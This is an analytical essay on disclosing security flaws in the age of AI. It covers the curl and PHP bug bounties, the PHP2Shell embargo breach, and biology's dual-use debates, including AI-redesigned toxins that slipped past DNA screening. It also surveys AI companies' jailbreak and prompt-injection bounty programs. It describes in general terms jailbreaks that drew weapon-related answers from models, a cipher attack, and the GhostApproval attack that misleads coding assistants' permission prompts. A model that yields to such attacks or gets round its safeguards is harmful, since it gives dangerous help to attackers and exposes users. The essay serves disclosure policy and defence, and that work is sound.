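A bounty works only if somebody has time to read the reports. Language models made it easy to produce a document that looks like a careful report, so a person hoping for payment could send dozens without checking whether any described a real flaw. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to remove the incentive to submit unresearched reports. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, even when they come from conscientious amateurs.

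The security team for PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, has had a similar burden. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, it published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team uses AI to check and group the reports, but a person makes each decision and works on every fix.

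Real findings cause a different problem, because they may be hard to keep secret. On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list where free software maintainers discuss flaws. His projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people searching with language models. He reasoned that if one person's model could find a flaw, another person's could too, and he was tempted to give up on embargoes for all such flaws. He also worried that if developers used an AI service to fix a secret flaw, the service might later reveal it to other users.

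In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Dahlman (2026) replied the same day that embargoes were still worth keeping. The lists in question allow embargoes of at most 14 days, much less than the time needed to train a new model, so leaks through training data are not the main danger. How easily others could find a flaw depends on how much effort it took to find. A small model on a home computer can find some flaws, while finding others might cost a company like Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Dahlman's main argument was that models have sped up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, and that without an embargo the same few maintainers would have to drop everything each time a report came in.

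In May, Walton (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, relayed Anthropic's suggestions that defenders use AI to sort reports, remove duplicates and draft fixes. Walton thought these sensible but warned that a project would need thorough automated tests because people would check less of the work themselves.

Dahlman's point about labor seems right, but it doesn't answer Stanley's. An embargo can spare the maintainers work and still fail to keep a flaw secret, as happened with PHP that autumn.

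### PHP2Shell

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the reported problems, a PHP developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request used up the available space at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to turn this into an attack. Each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or making servers easier to crash, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, later called "a structural failure". Because the problem was found inside the project, no outsider had set a deadline that would force a choice.

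On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet. On August 11 it reported a way to run commands on a PHP server without an account. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. AI had helped with the search (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*), and the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Three teams reporting the same fault within two weeks is good evidence for Stanley's suspicion that others will soon find what one person's model has found.

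The Foundation's security staff then made the fix their top priority. They arranged for large web hosts and software distributors to receive it early, and planned to release it to everyone on October 22.

On October 20, at about 15:00 UTC, the catalog numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. One of the people who posted them, a Hacker News user named petecooper, later apologized. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that petecooper had wanted to warn other PHP users about an urgent upcoming update and did not know about any embargo. Well-meaning outsiders often don't know that an embargo exists, so they can break it by accident.

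PHP announced that an important update was coming and moved the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation believed the copies sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

At 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours before the planned release, one of the distributors, Chainguard, published software packages containing the fix it had received in confidence. Moussouris (2026) describes both sides of the dispute in *PHP2Shell*. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said the company keeps embargoes unless there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and that there was such evidence in this case. The Foundation answered that it had found no working public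 exploit, and that Chainguard had let attackers study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

Later evidence partly supports Lorenc. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the catalog numbers leaked, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. But those attempts may not have succeeded, and Chainguard's decision protected its own customers at some risk to everyone else. When attackers are already active, there is a good case for releasing a fix early to everybody, which is different from one distributor releasing it alone.

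Lorenc also said that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, his team at Chainguard found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris concludes, "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." When Dan Kaminsky organized a secret repair of the internet's address system in 2008, the details stayed private for 13 days after the fixes shipped, until a security firm accidentally published them. Lorenc's team needed only one night, without a fix to study. This is a single account, and Lorenc had an interest in showing that secrecy was already pointless. Still, it gives reason to doubt that announcing only the affected product is harmless.

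Attacks increased rapidly once the fix was public. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had seen only thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the count was in the tens of thousands 45 minutes after the announcement and in the hundreds of thousands after two hours. It had reached millions by the following day. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, including services of Japanese banks and airlines.

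Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. A senior official at Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws looked "a little bit more complicated than expected" to exploit. By October 26 the clearest successes were against decoys, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on servers he had set up to make the attack easy. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, then withdrew the claim two days later. Trail of Bits, another security firm, said it had an exploit that worked on ordinary servers but did not release it.

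On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. Palo Alto's retraction is a reason to treat that report with caution, since it is hard to establish how an intruder first got in. If the report is correct, skilled attackers did real damage, but nothing like the mass break-ins many people had expected. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

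Whittaker credits the embargo with preventing many break-ins but also thinks everyone got lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck probably explains more of what happened after October 21, because from then on anyone could study the fix, yet most attackers still failed. The embargo mattered more before that date, because it gave the largest hosts time to prepare for an update they would otherwise have received at the same time as the attackers.

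Smaller sites had no such head start. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get the fix. On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened a similar route, so even people who had updated promptly in October had to update again.

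## What have the life sciences learned about publishing dangerous results?

People who run PHP websites had to update twice in the autumn of 2026, but a patch was available each time. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus spread more easily can rarely wait for a fix before publishing, because a vaccine may take years and nobody can recall a virus that has escaped. Biologists have therefore argued less about disclosure deadlines than about whether some experiments should be done at all and whether some details should ever be published.

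Life scientists call research with dangerous results dual-use research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) uses the term in its plain sense, for research whose results somebody could use as bioweapons. Much ordinary microbiology would qualify, so governments reserve special rules for experiments whose results somebody could misuse directly and with serious consequences.

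A funder can refuse to pay for a dangerous experiment, and a committee at the researcher's institution can demand changes or forbid it, both before the dangerous knowledge exists. A journal can ask for cuts or reject the paper, as the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals agreed in 2003 that they sometimes would. By then the authors, their colleagues and several reviewers already know the result, and the authors can try another journal.

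The last control is over materials. It still works after publication because someone who has read a paper may need to buy DNA to act on it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this control to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organizations later wrote software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily to check orders for dangerous sequences.

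### Bird flu in ferrets

The best-known publication dispute concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested this on ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a hybrid of H5N1 and the pandemic flu virus of 2009. Both viruses spread through the air between ferrets.

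Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had no power over the journals, but they held the papers back while asking the government for a way to give the full text to scientists who needed it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted a year.

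The government never found a workable way to share the details selectively. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this difficult, and somebody would have had to decide which flu laboratories qualified. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favored publishing in full after a delay. The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets that had caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent the final text abroad. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

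Supporters of publication argued that health officials could look for the same mutations in wild and farmed birds, and that vaccine developers would know which strains to prepare for. They also thought that secrecy had already failed, because a conference audience had heard the result and copies of the manuscripts had circulated. Opponents replied that few of the countries where H5N1 was common could sequence bird viruses fast enough to use a list of mutations. They worried about terrorists and about ordinary laboratories that might repeat the work with poorer containment and accidentally start a pandemic. Michael Osterholm, one of the minority of six, complained afterwards that officials had set up the March meeting to produce the outcome it did.

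Neither paper has led to a pandemic, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because a pandemic was always unlikely in any one year. The dispute is better evidence about redaction. The board recommended withholding details before anyone had a place to keep them or a rule for who could read them, so its members then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

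Afterwards the government put more effort into the earlier controls. In February 2013, a month after the flu researchers resumed work, it released two documents on research with H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### Horsepox and information hazards

In the H5N1 case, critics mostly wanted the details left out, but their complaint about horsepox was broader. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta assembled the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not a known danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated by 1980 and which only two laboratories officially hold. Tonix, an American drug company, paid about $100,000 for the work, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine.

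*PLOS ONE* published the study in January 2018, after two other journals rejected it. Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz argued that much the same approach could recreate smallpox, and that another group would need less skill and confidence now that a successful method had been published. They also doubted that the world needed this vaccine. Evans answered that the poliovirus synthesis had already shown where the technology was heading and that governments had to face it. The journal's dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

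Evans was probably right that experts already thought the synthesis possible. But a state or terrorist group deciding whether to fund a project cares a lot whether it is only thought possible or has already been done by a small team for $100,000. The journals' decisions also show that one journal's refusal achieves little, because the paper will still be published if another journal accepts it (a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse).

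Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that does harm or helps somebody do harm. Three of the types he lists are relevant here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many public facts are worth a wrongdoer's time. For example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

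All three types of hazard occur in AI demonstrations. The exact wording of a jailbreak is a data hazard, the idea that phrasing a request in verse gets past a refusal is an idea hazard, and the mere news that a jailbreak exists is an attention hazard. Redaction deals well only with data hazards. It might have worked for H5N1, but removing the methods from the horsepox paper would still have revealed that the synthesis had succeeded.

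Bostrom's paper is mainly a catalog and offers no procedure for deciding what to publish. Gregory Lewis and colleagues came closer to one in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They advise researchers to consider the hazard before doing the work, estimate how much the result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and release it in the way that most favors the well-meaning. The second step matters most for AI because it has researchers consider what a result would add to what attackers already have, rather than whether it is dangerous.

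Withholding details of a dangerous result can delay the discovery that it is less dangerous than feared. In 2013, scientists in California reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers because there seemed to be no antitoxin for it. Other laboratories therefore could not check the claim properly, and later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. Pliny's withheld jailbreak for "all models" is similarly hard for others to check.

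### What US policy now requires

US rules have changed repeatedly since the H5N1 dispute. In May 2024, the White House announced a policy that combined the rules for dual-use research with those for experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. *Science* reported that more studies would need special review. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. In its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such work.

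The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came more than fourteen months later, on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an eradicated or extinct one. If research might produce one of these outcomes, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five experts assess its risks and benefits. A single national body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

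The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky manuscripts. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary from the US health department, says the government does not intend to impede publishing. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, so reviewers can consider them when deciding whether an experiment should go ahead.

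It also has large gaps. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country or organization of concern, so a scientist may use AI to design a new pathogen but needs review before making it with federal money. Institutions that receive no federal funding are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures. The ferret experiments would certainly have needed review, but the horsepox synthesis, done in Canada with a company's money, would not have. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that a government working group will explore rules for privately funded research.

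Many biologists dislike the new definitions. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that they are so broad that stopping all the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. It is still unclear how agencies will apply it. In November 2026, research that NIH had already flagged remained on hold pending the agency's own requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

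Controls on materials have also tightened. On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires people with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIH-funded laboratories have until July 2027 to comply for DNA and until October 2027 for machines that make it. Amateurs are outside this rule too, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* objects that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing.

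### Tiered access

In 2023, two Microsoft scientists found a way past the DNA suppliers' screening and faced a problem that the H5N1 board had failed to solve. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, working with the biochemist David Baker, had used AI to rewrite the sequence of ricin, a poison, so that it looked unfamiliar but might still work. They sent the rewritten sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and virtually all the sequences passed the screening. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they took a paper on the work to a workshop in October 2023, where a biosecurity official from the National Security Council advised them against distributing it.

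For much of the next two years, the researchers kept to something very like a security embargo. Working with DNA synthesis companies and the makers of the screening software, they tested tens of thousands of redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins and wrote patches for the software. The patched tools flagged an average of about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The journal *Science* published the study in October 2025, and its summary, *The Paraphrase Project*, states that AI-redesigned sequences had been able to escape detection.

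The published paper gives the general method and the results. The team withheld the more dangerous data and code and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The plan also allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer sensitive, and provides for a successor if IBBIS closes.

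In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), under the same arrangement. Because an attacker might order a gene in pieces, the researchers cut 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through the four patched tools. Two tools reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. In laboratory tests on harmless proteins, current AI tools seemed unable to make proteins that both kept working and looked different enough to escape patched screening. But the patched tools still compare each order with known threats, so the researchers expect them to fail once AI can design working proteins that resemble no known threat.

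The authors also identified providers only by number ("Provider 1", "Provider 2") and did not say which company's tool did worst. This fits a goal of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, which wants disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The drawback is that honest customers can't tell either, and a weak supplier feels less public pressure to improve. AI jailbreakers nearly always name the model they have broken, which puts pressure on its developer but also shows attackers which model to target.

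Tiered access answers the objection that defeated redaction in 2012, because it provides a place to keep the withheld details and a procedure for reading them. Some biosecurity experts want to extend the approach to AI tools, as in NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). However, tiered access is expensive, and it favors people with institutional backing, since applicants without an affiliation have little to enter when the form asks for one. Independent AI researchers have no comparable archive, so Owiredu-Ashley has to decide alone whether to share the withheld *ADVERSA* prompts with each stranger who asks.

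### Amateur biologists and their codes

Biology also has amateurs. By 2011, several cities had community laboratories where people without a university post could do simple genetic experiments. That year DIYbio.org, a network of these hobbyists, held meetings in Europe and North America where delegates drafted two short codes of ethics. Both call for safety, openness and exclusively peaceful purposes. The European code also calls for modesty, meaning that amateurs should remember they don't know everything.

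The codes set no penalties and name no one to enforce them. They also say almost nothing about withholding a result. The people who wrote them saw openness as a protection, because neighbors and officials would trust a laboratory that hid nothing. The usual projects were also far too simple to produce results like those in the H5N1 papers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the codes changed anyone's behavior. They didn't restrain everyone. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sells gene-editing kits to hobbyists, injected himself with a gene-editing mixture before an audience. The amateurs' record has been good overall, but there are other explanations for it. In a 2013 survey of 359 of them for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Grushkin, Kuiken and Millett found that only 8% worked exclusively at home, so most had other people around who could object to a reckless plan. The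 FBI had sent agents to get to know the community, and dangerous pathogens were hard to obtain. A code for AI jailbreakers would have fewer such safeguards behind it, since most jailbreakers work alone and need no materials.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Biology and AI differ most in how people can repair the harm and what it takes to repeat it. A developer can change a hosted model, one that runs on its own servers, for all users at once, whereas nobody can update a population against a new virus. On the other hand, someone who reads the H5N1 papers still needs a laboratory, the virus and years of training, while anyone with an account can paste in a prompt. A fresh jailbreak is therefore easier to misuse than almost any biology paper, but usually for a much shorter time and with less at stake. Some demonstrations lack that protection:

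| What the researcher publishes | Who can undo the harm | What a copier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that jailbreaks a hosted model | The developer, for all users | An account |
| A model's answer about making a weapon | Nobody, once others have saved it | Materials, equipment and skill |
| A way to remove safeguards from a downloadable model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | A computer that can run the model |
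| False pages planted on the web | The author, but only for the original pages | A website |

AI answers about biological or chemical weapons come closest to the cases in this section. Such an answer is still useful to an attacker after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it, when the prompt itself is nearly harmless. The answer is therefore the greater concern, whereas in most jailbreak posts people worry about the prompt and treat the output as proof. The researcher normally can't check whether the answer is correct, because testing it would be dangerous and probably illegal, and showing it to a series of experts would spread it. A screenshot with the answer blacked out is usually all the public needs, and the developer can judge the rest from the full conversation. Some AI companies now run separate bounties for biological jailbreaks and keep the reports confidential.

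Attacks on downloadable models resemble dangerous results in biology because nobody can repair the copies already in circulation. Waiting 90 days before publishing such an attack protects people only if the developer uses the time to warn them or delay another release. Lewis and colleagues' advice about considering what a result adds is especially useful here. Methods for stripping safeguards from open models are already widely available, so one more variant may add little, while the first method that works on a model with unusually strong protections could add a great deal.

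Biology is a poor guide to publishing ordinary jailbreaks of hosted models, because its habit of permanent secrecy would hide flaws that developers can repair. The protein study fits AI better than H5N1 or horsepox because it involved both a flaw that software companies could patch and a harm that no one could fix. The researchers kept the whole finding secret until the patches were ready, then published the flaw but continued to restrict the sequences.

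## What do AI companies ask of outsiders who find flaws?

Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has only the channels its developer offers, whereas the protein researchers had an archive for their dangerous material and a committee to decide who could see it. AI companies handle flaws in their software much as other technology companies do, with a public address for reports, a bounty and an agreed publication date. Most exclude jailbreaks from these programs, and the two that pay for jailbreaks ask the finder to stay silent in return.

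### Different rules for software and for models

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it paid for security flaws but excluded problems with the content of prompts and answers. In a passage TechTarget quoted, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs".

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was about to test one. In *Model safety bug bounty*, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gave them access to a safeguard it had not yet released.

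For ordinary software flaws, both companies now ask for something close to coordinated disclosure. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It asks the finder to keep the details private while it works on a fix, then agrees on a publication date with them. It generally doesn't assign public catalog numbers to flaws on its own servers. ChatGPT runs on those servers, so a flaw there can appear and be fixed without any public record unless OpenAI or the finder writes about it.

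In the May 2026 terms of its security bounty, Anthropic also supports publication, but it asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. The terms set no deadline for giving it. Reports must also come without conditions, and Anthropic alone judges whether a finder acted in good faith and so qualifies for its promise not to sue. A finder who gave Anthropic a 90-day deadline, as Project Zero does with software makers, would arguably risk losing that promise. Finders may still tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' services.

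Security flaws also earn the highest rewards. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than fourfold on average, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for well-documented reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also increased bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's $6,500 bounty dated from September 1 and did not qualify.

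The documentation bonus rewards a reliable proof of concept because engineers can use it to isolate the fault. It also gives finders a financial reason to take an attack further, and doing so was the questionable part of Hacktron's work.

OpenAI has since begun accepting reports of some flaws that fit neither category. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers problems that can cause real harm without meeting the usual definition of a security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). These include prompt injections that take over a user's agent, a version of the model that can act on the user's behalf. The top payment is $7,500, according to Quinn, a technology journalist. Had the program existed in 2024, Rehberger could have sent it his report about false memories in ChatGPT, which OpenAI closed as a safety issue.

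A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's program. This rule keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes unreliable attacks that are dangerous at scale. For example, a web page that hijacks one in ten visiting agents would not qualify, even though it would succeed in about 1,000 of 10,000 visits. The program does not cover jailbreaks.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

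The table lists the main channels for reporting jailbreaks at five companies in the summer of 2026. It combines the companies' terms with the survey by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In each case, the company decides how serious a report is.

| Company and channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Top payment | NDA and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | $50,000 | NDA; publication only with consent |
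| Anthropic: bounty for biological, chemical and similar weapons | Universal jailbreaks | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | $25,000 (2025) | NDA; publication only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreak program | Jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Anyone | None | No NDA; publication after agreeing on the timing |
| Google: feedback inside the product | Individual harmful answers | Any user | None | No NDA |
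| xAI (now part of SpaceX): safety email address | Problems with its models | Anyone | None | No NDA |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its program | – | – | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic also accept other jailbreak reports but don't pay for them. OpenAI takes these through a web form and Anthropic by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider such routes inadequate for the most dangerous findings. In their experience, a report often reaches the right team only if the finder knows someone on it.

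Google says it relies on feedback inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a disclosure program unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback tools, they found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and can't track what happens next. A separate form for unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method that produced the answer.

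The two sides are partly talking about different repairs. Making a model refuse reliably takes a long time and may never completely succeed, but a filter can often block a known technique much sooner. Outside reports help with filtering even if Google is right about the slower repair. Google's reason is a stronger argument against bounties, which need a clear point at which a flaw counts as fixed, than against a monitored inbox for reports.

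Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies grade reports by criteria they don't publish. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testers has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Even so, Gleave finds that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. An amateur would presumably have even less influence. Gleave is not a neutral witness, because FAR.AI would benefit from stronger rules on outside testing, but few people have seen the process at so many companies.

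### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began paying for biological jailbreaks in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online. *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to use a single prompt, in a fresh conversation, to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated both offers that September for a new model. By April 2026, the test in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions, for the same $25,000 prize.

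In July, OpenAI (2026) replaced these temporary rounds with a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience. Accepted applicants sign an NDA.

For the GPT-5.5 round, the NDA covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (completions are the model's answers). Keeping the prompts and answers private makes sense for biology, but the rest is harder to justify. "Findings" seems to stop participants from revealing even that the safeguards failed, and "communications" would stop them from revealing that OpenAI took months to reply.

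Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were mostly critical of that round. Commenters complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the program had no responsible way to report flaws. One was interested in the work but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

We can't tell from forum comments how many capable people stayed away, but the complaint about rejected submissions follows from the rules. OpenAI promised the full $25,000 only for the first complete success and left smaller awards to its discretion. A researcher who came second could have given up the right to publish and received nothing.

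Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found it unclear, for both OpenAI and Anthropic, whether these NDAs let someone who finds a flaw warn another company whose model has the same one. They say the strongest jailbreaks are the most likely to cause this problem, because they tend to work on several companies' models.

### Anthropic's closed and open programs

Anthropic's bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks resembles OpenAI's. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered researchers up to $25,000 to find universal jailbreaks in filters it had not yet released. Participants may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without Anthropic's express consent.

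The cyber program Anthropic opened in July 2026 has almost the opposite terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. However, the program covers only one model and pays nothing. Anthropic announced it together with a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government had cut off access to it because of an alleged cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic urgently needed to show it had a credible way to handle such reports. Anthropic announced the program just after restoring the model, which fits this explanation.

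The subject matter may also explain some of it, since biological dangers can rarely be fixed the way software flaws can. In its announcement, Anthropic cites the long-held view among security researchers that responsibly publishing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix.

That argument supports tighter limits on what people publish about biological jailbreaks. But it doesn't explain why only selected researchers may use the formal program for reporting them, or why jailbreaks for less dangerous purposes, such as fraud, have no open program. Pressure therefore seems to better explain why Anthropic opened the cyber program first, although the security world's tradition of publication probably made that decision easier.

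### What happens to a report

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. It may have acted on the report without telling anyone, but Barton-Cooper could not tell whether it had, and so could not judge when it would be safe to publish.

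Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits could explain such silence, because a record that a company knew about a danger might help someone sue it later. They offer no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a shortage of staff to answer reports.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) gives a fuller record of reporting one kind of jailbreak to three companies. Rivasseau, of McGill University, wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, but got no meaningful answer. Rivasseau then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One replied, received a detailed report and promised to circulate it.

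OpenAI responded much better. Rivasseau filled in its web form on May 20 and heard back within days. OpenAI's support staff received a full transcript and passed the findings to the responsible teams. Google received two reports the same day through the feedback tool in its Gemini chatbot and did not reply to either.

Rivasseau found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, but by May 20 the company had published a separate email address for jailbreaks. It appears in the terms of Anthropic's security bounty, dated May 7, just below the statement that the bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks. Few people with a jailbreak to report would look there. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a more obvious place, but it covers technical flaws in the company's systems. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* gives the user-safety address that Rivasseau had already tried.

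The companies' replies were a poor guide to what they did. By June 5, one of Google's models seemed to give shorter and less harmful answers to the attack, although Google had never replied. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, which restricted a setting that customers could previously change, as Rivasseau had recommended. Rivasseau would like to think the report contributed but can't show that it did, and both companies may have had other reasons. Rivasseau reports no comparable change at OpenAI, which had been the most responsive. An outsider deciding when to publish therefore learns more from retesting the model than from a friendly reply, though even if the attack now fails, the fix may not last.

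Companies may also disagree about whether a finding is a flaw. In July 2026 the security firm Wiz published GhostApproval, a weakness in six AI programming assistants that ask the user's permission before making certain changes. Wiz found that a malicious code project could make the permission request misleading, so that the user unknowingly approved changes to files outside the project. In the worst case, an attacker could then run commands on the user's computer.

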